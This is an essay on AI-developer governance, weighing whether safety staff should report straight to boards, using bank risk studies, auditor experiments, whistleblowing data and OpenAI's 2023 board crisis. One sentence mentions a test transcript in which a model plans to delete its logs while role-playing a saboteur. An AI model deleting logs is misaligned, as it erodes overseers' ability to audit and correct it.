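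The National Law Review makes a better case for the accord. Detailed technical rules could soon be out of date, whereas a requirement for controls, independent tests and board oversight might last much longer. If Congress later turned the accord into law, the companies would already have some experience of which parts worked. But this argument depends on outsiders being able to learn from the companies' experience, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audit reports.

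Breaking a voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a listed company falsely told investors that an independent auditor reported to its board committee, they might be able to sue. Consumer protection law also bans deceptive claims. But these laws only punish a company for misdescribing its arrangements, so a company with weak arrangements could avoid liability under them by describing those arrangements accurately.

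The companies could make the January deadline easy to check without revealing anything sensitive. Each could publish the names of the committee's members and its auditor, the date of the meeting, and whether the auditor spoke to the directors without executives present.

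## What studies of reporting lines have found

The White House accord is based on the assumption that directors will learn more if safety auditors report to them. Researchers have tested similar assumptions on banks, internal auditors and company hotlines, with mixed results. Banks whose risk officers reported to the board did better in the 2008 financial crisis, but the study included only seven such banks. In an experiment, internal auditors gave directors milder warnings about fraud than they gave managers.

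### Seven banks with a direct line

A bank's chief risk officer has a similar job to an AI developer's head of safety, because both watch for rare, very large losses while other executives pursue growth. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied whether it mattered whom this officer reported to. They compared US banks' governance arrangements for 2006, taken mostly from annual reports and other filings, with the banks' stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

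The full sample has 372 banks, but the test of reporting lines covers 85 because the smaller banks didn't disclose enough about their risk officers. At seven of the 85, the chief risk officer reported directly to the board, and at six, to the chief executive. Most of the other 72 had no chief risk officer among their top executives.

The table compares each group with those 72 banks, adjusting for differences in size, capital, loans and other characteristics. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published results.

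| | Officer reports to the board (7 banks) | Officer reports to the chief executive (6 banks) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock return over 18 months | 24 points higher (7 to 41) | 28 points lower (0 to 55) |
| Return on equity, 2007 and 2008 combined | 10 points higher (0 to 19) | 17 points lower (1 to 33) |

These estimates favour a direct line, but the difference seems too large for the reporting line alone to explain. The two groups' stock returns differ by 52 points, twice the average loss among the 85 banks. The groups are also so small that one unusual bank could substantially change the average. If one of the seven had beaten expectations by 70 points for an unrelated reason, it would have raised the group's average by ten points.

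The study also can't show how direct these reporting lines were, because it counted a bank as having one if its chief risk officer reported to the board, regardless of who set the officer's pay or could dismiss them.

Aebi and colleagues found that having a risk committee, apart from how often it met, was associated with returns about 31 points lower, while each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On these figures, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year to be better than no committee, but the average one met about four times. Only about 20 of the banks had a risk committee, so seven is not a reliable target, but the results suggest that a board gains little from a committee that rarely meets.

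Researchers would struggle to repeat this comparison on today's large US banks, because federal rules now require their chief risk officers to have two reporting lines.

### Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers

Suppose a cautious chief executive keeps her bank out of risky mortgages. She is also happy for the chief risk officer to report to the directors, because he will mostly tell them that she is being careful. When the crisis comes, her bank does well and the reporting line gets the credit, although her caution explains both the reporting line and the bank's performance.

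Aebi and colleagues measured each bank's structure before the crisis, so losses in the crisis can't have caused it. But a common cause, such as caution, could still explain both the structure and the results. To rule that out, they would have needed something that changed banks' reporting lines without affecting their results in any other way, and they acknowledge they had nothing suitable.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored the strength of risk management at 72 large US bank holding companies every year from 1994 to 2009. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that person was an executive officer and one of the five best-paid people there, and if their pay was high compared with the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with experience in finance.

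The study mainly covers the risk officer's standing and the quality of the board committee, because its main index leaves out the reporting line. An alternative version of the index adds whether the managers' own risk committee reported to the board instead of the chief executive, and it gave similar results.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured risk by the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year, which was 4.7% for the average bank. A score one standard deviation higher (a typical difference) went with a fall 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, which would bring the average down to between 4.1% and 4.4%. This effect is modest, and much more plausible than a 52-point gap in returns.

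They found some evidence for the "business model channel", their term for the idea that a bank's culture determines both its risks and its controls. Banks with the largest extreme losses during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade than other banks of similar size. These banks also strengthened it no more than the others did, though they presumably would have if they had learned from their losses.

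Culture doesn't seem to explain everything, though. The 13.2% figure comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, so a permanently cautious culture can't account for it. A change of attitude still could, for instance if worried executives cut a bank's risks and promoted its risk officer at the same time. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's later score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. Higher predicted scores still went with lower risk. This method works only if the other banks' changes had no separate connection with a bank's later risks, which is debatable because banks of similar size often have similar businesses.

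It is also unclear whether strong risk management helped, as one would expect, by keeping banks away from bad investments. In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that high-scoring banks held fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. In the 2012 version, this difference is no longer statistically significant once they account for the very large holdings of the biggest banks.

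The score only loosely predicted whether individual banks would survive. JPMorgan Chase scored 1.178 before the crisis, and Citigroup, which needed a government rescue, scored 0.482. But Wachovia scored 0.830, well above the average of about 0.67, and was close to failure when Wells Fargo agreed to buy it in 2008.

### Auditors who softened their warnings

An experiment can avoid the problem of cautious companies choosing their own structures, because the researchers decide who reports to whom. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess fraud risk, varying the level of risk and whether the auditors reported to management or to the audit committee.

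In an experiment by Norman and colleagues, internal auditors who reported to the audit committee gave lower assessments of fraud risk than those who reported to management, the opposite of what supporters of a direct line would expect. The researchers attribute this to the auditors seeing more personal threat in reporting a high risk to directors than to managers. The IIA, which offers its members a report on the experiment, says the study arose from a concern that giving audit committees more power over internal auditors might create new threats to the auditors' objectivity.

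An auditor may be more afraid to report likely fraud to the directors than to a manager. A manager may quietly discuss fixing the controls with her, but the directors may question the chief executive, who will want to know what she based her report on. If she turns out to be wrong, she has embarrassed her colleagues in front of the people who control her job.

The main weakness is that the auditors were responding to an experiment, with no real fraud and no jobs at stake. A lower assessment also isn't necessarily a worse one. Auditors may exaggerate to managers, because a false alarm to them has few consequences, and think harder about what they tell directors.

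Cynthia Cooper did the opposite at WorldCom and took her suspicions to the audit committee's chair. But she had found false entries in the accounts, and leaving those out of a report is much harder than softening a judgement about how likely fraud is.

A good relationship with directors may not be enough to make auditors speak up. Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam (2009) ran an experiment with Australian internal auditors and found that a strong relationship with the audit committee did not appear to affect the auditors' willingness to report (*Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*).

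Internal auditors can still face pressure from elsewhere in the company. FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015) describes a survey of 494 heads of internal audit in North America. More than half said they had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told to stay out of high-risk areas. Some were threatened with dismissal, and others reported budget cuts. The survey shows how common such pressure is, but not which reporting line best prevents it.

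### Complaints, fines and lawsuits

The largest of these studies concerns ordinary employees. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines and web forms for other businesses.

Companies with more internal reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre. The most likely explanation is that the number of reports depends heavily on whether employees think reporting is worthwhile, and not only on how much misconduct there is. When employees think it is worthwhile, managers hear about problems early enough to fix them before a regulator or court gets involved.

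How a reporting system is used matters as well as the number of reports. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, which discusses a 2018 version of the study, explains that a system is in active use when more employees take part, their reports contain more information and management follows up more often. US law requires every listed company to have a channel for accounting complaints, but Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* notes that use of these systems varies widely. Use of California's anonymous process for AI safety staff could vary in the same way, since a developer can set up a form that nobody trusts.

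The study's main weakness, as with the banks, is that a well-run company may both encourage complaints and break fewer laws, so a new hotline might do little for a badly run one. All the companies also used the same provider, and companies that use other providers may differ.

The study also provides less support for bypassing management than it may appear to. It measures how extensively management reviewed the reports, so its successful cases include many in which managers dealt with the complaint. It doesn't compare these cases with complaints that went straight to directors.

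A later laboratory experiment suggests that follow-up is essential. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested systems in which the company punishes misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which the paper describes as the usual practice. Such a system may do harm, and it could also give the false impression that a company is following the rules. Field evidence is scarce because outsiders rarely see what happens inside these systems.

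### What carries over to AI developers

None of these studies involved an AI developer. The experiment on auditors is probably the most relevant, because it concerns people judging an uncertain risk, as a head of safety does when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Fear of the board's reaction could lead her to describe a risk as "moderate" to directors after calling it "serious" to the chief executive.

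Directors could check for this by comparing what she wrote to the chief executive with what she sent to the committee. If the committee's version is usually milder, the direct line isn't working as intended. She could also finish her assessment before she knows whether the chief executive or the committee will read it first. Regular meetings should help as well, since bringing bad news to the directors is less unusual when she sees them every month.

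Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management had higher stock returns in the crisis years, but not in other years. The value of a head of safety's work may also be hard to see in a year without a disaster, when its most visible result could be a delayed launch. Directors who judge her by that year's results may be tempted to cut her budget shortly before her work is needed.

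The number of complaints is much less useful at an AI developer. The companies in Stubben and Welch's study averaged nearly 2,000 reports each, whereas a developer might average six complaints a year about model safety. Even if nothing changed at the developer, it would receive three or fewer in about 15% of years by chance. Directors would learn more from checking what happened to each complaint.

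The bank studies' measures of success don't carry over well to AI companies either. Share prices show every day how investors rate a bank, but a dangerous model could harm the public without costing the developer's shareholders much. The crisis hit all the banks at once, whereas a developer with poor safeguards could be lucky for years. There are also too few frontier developers for a similar comparison, since even seven banks are too few to settle the question.

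Researchers could more easily repeat the auditors' experiment with AI safety staff. They could give everyone the same ambiguous test results and ask half to write to the chief executive and half to a board committee. If the staff writing to the committee rated the model safer, developers would know that a direct reporting line to the board needs more protection than a place on the committee's agenda.

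A developer could also record how long each incident takes to reach a director after an employee first notices something wrong. If these delays became shorter after the head of safety gained a direct line, that would be some evidence that the line helps. But a company that had just suffered an attack would probably improve its monitoring at the same time, which could also shorten the delays.

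## Does the case for bypassing management hold?

No study has tested a direct line at an AI developer, so the case for one still rests mainly on an argument. It has four premises:

1. Managers have reasons to withhold or soften bad news about safety.
2. A direct line gives directors better information than those managers do.
3. Well-informed directors act on what they learn.
4. The benefits outweigh the costs.

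### Managers' reasons to soften bad news

In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former directors repeated their complaints about Sam Altman under oath. Helen Toner testified that management routinely didn't tell directors about major developments, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). In a video deposition reported by Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one.

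Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a podcast interview, but Toner and McCauley had both voted to dismiss Altman. The jury's verdict against Musk on 18 May (Fortune, 2026) doesn't settle whether Altman misled the directors, because Musk's claim was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Evidence about one chief executive also can't show how others behave, so the premise depends more on the incentives they all face.

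Executives have a good reason to want bad news early, because they could lose their jobs and much of their wealth if a model causes a disaster. But they don't bear all of the harm. Suppose a launch is worth $1 billion to a company and has a 3% chance of doing $50 billion of damage to the public, of which the company would pay a tenth. The expected damage is $1.5 billion, but the company's expected share is only $150 million. An executive who thinks only about the company would launch, and might play down the risk to directors who also think about the public.

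Executives also can't soften news they haven't heard, such as the significance of the agents' message board at OpenAI in early July 2026. The premise that executives soften news still holds, but it explains only some of the cases in which directors learn late.

### Are safety staff more reliable?

Safety staff have interests of their own. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with a large stake in a start-up's future profits. It argues that they may threaten the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic more than ordinary shareholders do. A head of safety with valuable shares is a superstakeholder, even if she reports to the board.

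Staff can also exaggerate. A researcher whose team gets more money when a danger looks serious has a reason to overstate the danger, and may do so sincerely. Office politics can affect what directors hear too. Mira Murati supplied much of the material in Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman, and the board then made her interim chief executive. Her promotion isn't evidence of a bad motive, and within three days she had signed the staff letter asking for Altman's return. But when evidence against a chief executive comes from a possible successor, directors should check it with extra care.

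Some of that evidence was hard for them to check. According to The Verge Today (2026), it included allegations about how Altman had managed Y Combinator, the start-up incubator where he worked before OpenAI.

Raw test material can mislead directors even when nobody has selected it. A transcript in which a model plans to delete its logs looks alarming to a director who doesn't know that the testers told the model to play a saboteur.

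A direct line can still be useful even if it is no more accurate than management's account, because directors would have both. Suppose each account includes 60% of serious problems. If they miss problems independently, directors hear about 84% of them (1 − 0.4²). The real gain would be smaller, since both accounts may depend on the same test or the same broken monitor. People who report directly to the board may also soften their warnings, as the internal auditors did with audit committees.

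Two accounts that use terms differently can also confuse directors. Schuett recommends that everyone who reports on risk to the board use the same terms, threat models and thresholds. A disagreement between the chief executive and the head of safety would then be more likely to reflect a real difference of opinion.

### Why the 2023 dismissal didn't last

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors acted on inside information and removed Sam Altman as CEO, but he returned within days. The table distinguishes what the directors lacked from what a direct reporting line to the board could have supplied.

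| What the directors needed | What they had | Could a direct line have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sutskever's memo, partly second-hand, and their own experience | Yes, with earlier evidence that was easier to check |
| Legal power | Full control of the company | No |
| Practical power | Little, because the company depended on Microsoft and its staff | No |
| A public explanation | A statement that Altman had not been candid, with no examples | Perhaps, if it had produced evidence they could publish |
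| Staff support | About 70 of 770 employees did not sign the letter threatening to leave | Perhaps, if staff had already known and trusted the directors |

OpenAI's directors had unusually strong legal power. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, explain that the directors fully controlled the operating company and apparently had no duty except to OpenAI's mission. Microsoft owned 49% of that company but learned of Altman's dismissal only moments before it happened. It publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI the same day, while privately pressing for his return. Two days later it announced that Altman, Greg Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. This gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go, so their threat to leave was credible.

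Better information would not have removed that threat, but it might have helped the directors explain themselves. They could have shown employees a dated record of what the Deployment Safety Board had approved and what Altman had told them. They could not easily publish a secret memo containing private messages and second-hand claims. Without such a record, the argument went badly. Fried and Reiter report that when Jason Kwon told the board that its duty could not be to let the company die, a director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The reply may have been correct, but it would hardly have reassured people whose jobs depended on the company.

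The staff letter may also overstate how many employees supported Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft. She thought Microsoft would be even less committed to safety, according to an account published by Sarkari Forms. A board that had explained its reasons and offered a convincing plan for keeping the company together might have won over employees like her.

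Fried and Reiter raise a different problem, that directors with a social mission may do too much. In their view, the dismissal endangered investors and made OpenAI less safe, because several safety-minded people later left. Campbell's testimony partly supports this. She said the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience, and that by the end of 2024 OpenAI had decided to close her team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control.

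Fried and Reiter's other main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Its independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, and in 2021 they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever responded by giving the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently, against the directors' wishes. The directors don't seem to have lacked information, so a direct line would not have helped. Two cases are too few to show that such directors usually fail, and Fried and Reiter accept that this structure might work elsewhere.

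Information probably helps directors most with decisions smaller than dismissing a chief executive. OpenAI's directors could have corrected the record on GPT-4 additions within days, and asked for a monthly list of approvals, if a head of safety had regularly sent them the joint panel's decisions. Fewer employees would threaten to resign over a request for a list than over a dismissal. Directors who deal with such problems early may also never come to see dismissal as their only choice.

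### What executives might stop telling the board

Directors both advise and supervise the chief executive, and both jobs depend partly on what he tells them. In Adams and Ferreira's (2007) model, from *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, sharing information gets the chief executive better advice but also makes the directors more likely to overrule him. An independent board is more willing to overrule him, which gives him a stronger reason to withhold information.

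In a simplified version with invented numbers, a chief executive knows about a worrying test result. He would gain 10 points from good board advice but lose 40 if he no longer controlled the decision.

| | Friendly board | Independent board |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that directors overrule him if he keeps quiet | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that they overrule him if he tells them | 20% | 40% |
| Expected cost to him of telling them | 15% of 40, or 6 points | 30% of 40, or 12 points |
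| Value of their advice | 10 points | 10 points |
| What he does | Tells them | Keeps quiet |
| How often they actually overrule him | 20% | 10% |

The friendly board overrules the CEO twice as often because it knows what is going on. This is a serious objection to making a board tougher without changing how it gets information.

A direct line from the head of safety changes the result, because the independent board may hear about the test even if the chief executive keeps quiet. If the head of safety reports 80% of such test results to the board, it will overrule the chief executive in 34% of cases (80% of 40% plus 20% of 10%). The company could instead choose a moderately friendly board, and the toughest one the chief executive would still confide in would overrule him in about 33% of cases. The head of safety therefore has to report about four-fifths of the bad results for the independent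 board to match that rate, and the chief executive still loses the board's advice on everything he keeps to himself.

The real model is more complicated, but it has similar implications for reform. In a 2005 draft of the paper, Adams and Ferreira conclude that greater board independence won't improve governance unless boards also get better access to information. They also explain that a company can't simply punish a chief executive for concealing things, because part-time directors may not know what they should have been told. A notice rule partly solves this by listing in advance what the chief executive has to report.

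The model has limits as a guide to AI safety. It measures value to shareholders and leaves out harm to the public. In the model, the chief executive also always knows the important facts, which wasn't true at OpenAI in June 2026. And the direct line covers only safety, so the chief executive could still become less open about strategy, rivals or his own doubts, none of which an evaluation report would contain.

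A company can reduce this drawback by having different people advise and monitor. Adams and Ferreira compare American boards with the two-board system used in countries such as Germany, and suggest that an audit committee can work somewhat like a separate supervisory board. A developer's safety committee could do the same, while the chief executive asks other directors for advice. But this works only if the two groups don't tell each other everything, which would be hard at OpenAI because its two boards overlap so much.

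Directors can also encourage candour by agreeing in advance how they will use bad news. *Biased Boards*, a later economic model, finds that communication improves when a board can commit in this way. For example, a committee could promise that a result slightly above a threshold will lead to more tests rather than an immediate halt. The chief executive would then have less to fear from reporting it.

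### Blurred authority and slower decisions

A head of safety with a direct line to the board may receive instructions from two sources. If a director asks her for another week of tests and the chief executive tells her to finish on Friday, she needs to know which instruction to follow. Directors can avoid this conflict by using the line only for questions and reports. If they want to change a decision, the committee or the full board should tell the chief executive.

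Overruling a chief executive can weaken his authority. Adams and Ferreira quote the business scholar Joseph Bower, who wrote that formally overruling a chief executive is almost the same as dismissing him. His example was Douglas Daft of Coca-Cola, who kept his job after the board overruled him but had much less power. If directors ask good questions before the chief executive announces a decision, he can change his mind without a public defeat.

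A direct line also needs some cooperation from the people it bypasses. Schuett takes six conditions for successful technology audits from earlier research and applies them to AI. They include support from senior management and trust between auditors and the people they examine. A chief executive who resents the direct line can't easily stop a report from reaching directors but can make the facts hard to collect.

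Notifying directors of launches seems to take little time unless they decide to intervene. If the hypothetical developer sends its directors 15 launch notices a year, each notice leads to five questions, and each answer takes half a day, staff spend about 38 working days a year answering, which is less than two months of one person's work. Longer delays usually happen because somebody has found a reason to wait, and they are worthwhile if the reason is good.

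### The incentive not to know

A reporting rule can make people less willing to learn bad news. Adams and Ferreira assume that a chief executive learns the important facts without effort. They note, however, that if he has to work to find them, he has less reason to look when the board may use what he finds to overrule him.

For example, an executive is considering an extra test that would take a week and has a 30% chance of finding a danger. If he could handle a bad result privately, fixing the problem would delay the launch by 14 days. If he had to tell the board, he would expect a delay of 60 days. The expected delay from running the test is therefore about 11 days without the reporting rule (7 + 0.3 × 14) and 25 days with it (7 + 0.3 × 60). The rule gives him more reason to skip the test, even though the danger is the same.

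Records strengthen this incentive because stockholders could later use them in court. A director who has read a written warning must act or explain why she didn't, while one who never received it has an excuse. Researchers may also hesitate to write down a tentative worry if they expect it to appear in a lawsuit.

Directors can reduce these incentives by making ignorance a disadvantage too. A company could treat a model as dangerous until the company has run a fixed set of tests on it, which would remove the advantage of skipping one. The head of safety could report which tests the company did not run, along with the results of those it did. Minutes showing that directors investigated a warning can also protect them, since they are useful evidence of good faith. But no rule can require a test for a danger that nobody has thought of, so some of the incentive will remain.

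### A trusted chief executive with good board papers

Some economists argue that friendly boards can work better than suspicious ones. In *Is a friendly board a better board?* (2006), Renée Adams says that an emphasis on independence helps a board monitor but limits its ability to advise. In *Strong managers, weak boards?*, she and Daniel Ferreira also doubt that friendly boards have systematically failed shareholders. At OpenAI, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers came close to this view when they wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming.

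In *Biased Boards* (2024), published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Tim Baldenius, Xiaojing Meng and Lin Qiu explain when such trust makes sense. In their model, a somewhat friendly board is usually best when the chief executive is well informed, because he has a lot to tell the board. When he is less well informed, a somewhat antagonistic board is better, because it has a stronger incentive to gather its own information. The easier it is for directors to gather information, the less friendly the board should be.

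This helps show when directors can rely on a trusted chief executive. He may know more than anyone about a planned funding round or a negotiation with a government, and directors could learn most by talking frankly with him. He may know much less about a hacking evaluation that one team is running overnight, and however honest he is, he can't include in the board papers what he hasn't heard.

It is also difficult for directors to test their trust in a chief executive if all their evidence comes from him. A direct line to the safety team could help an honest chief executive, because directors would see that his account matched the team's. If the two accounts agreed for several years, the committee could reasonably ask fewer questions.

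### Regulators and public disclosure

Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson from their time on OpenAI's board. In a 2024 article in The Economist, which Fried and Reiter cite, they argued that AI companies must not govern themselves. Alex Pascal similarly prefers legal liability and regulation to the White House accord. Schuett agrees that developers shouldn't "grade their own homework", but thinks future regulation could require them to have internal audit.

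The strongest argument for this view is about competition. Fried and Reiter point out that if one company's directors give up a profitable opportunity for safety reasons, rivals without such directors will rush to take it. An informed board can delay only its own company's model, whereas a regulator can impose the same delay on every company.

But regulators have an information problem too, because they are further from the company than its directors are. A developer can publish only part of a report about a biological weapons test, so public disclosure can't replace people who are entitled to read the full report. Disclosure also often comes after the decision, as it did in OpenAI's 2026 incidents, while directors can ask questions before a launch.

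A law could combine the two. The National Law Review suggests that Congress could require independent assessments and have them sent to an independent board committee, while regulators set minimum standards for auditors' independence, testing methods and confidentiality. Directors would then have a legal right to the information, and a regulator could check that they had received it. This seems better than relying on either alone, although a law would take longer to pass than a board resolution.

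### Directors who won't use the information

Directors may ignore bad news if acting on it would upset the people who chose them. Fried and Reiter summarise Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita's argument that investors appoint the directors of for-profit companies and often tie directors' pay to the share price. Directors therefore have strong reasons to put shareholders first. Tallarita made a similar argument about OpenAI in 2023, writing that even creative governance structures will have difficulty restraining the profit motive.

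This is less true of OpenAI and Anthropic, where investors don't choose most of the directors. The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the Trust, explains that the Trust's shares carry only a very small financial claim, so trustees have little to gain from a profitable launch.

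Investors still have some power over both boards. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the foundation can remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors in any 12 months, although the foundation alone chooses the replacements. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can override the trust. The lawyers who designed the trust say the required majority grows over time, because the company will need a firmer commitment as its technology becomes more powerful. A director who often delays launches could therefore have reason to worry that investors will remove her, at OpenAI, or override the trust that gave her the seat, at Anthropic.

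Safety information is useful even to directors who care only about profit, because a catastrophe could destroy the company. They would probably act on a result that threatened the business but do little about one that mainly threatened the public. One independent-minded director can also make a difference without winning a vote, as Toner did by asking for the paperwork on GPT-4.

If a founder has chosen every director and none of them wants to challenge him, a direct line from the safety team to the board may change very little before a launch. It would still leave a record of what the team told the board and when, which a court or regulator could later demand.
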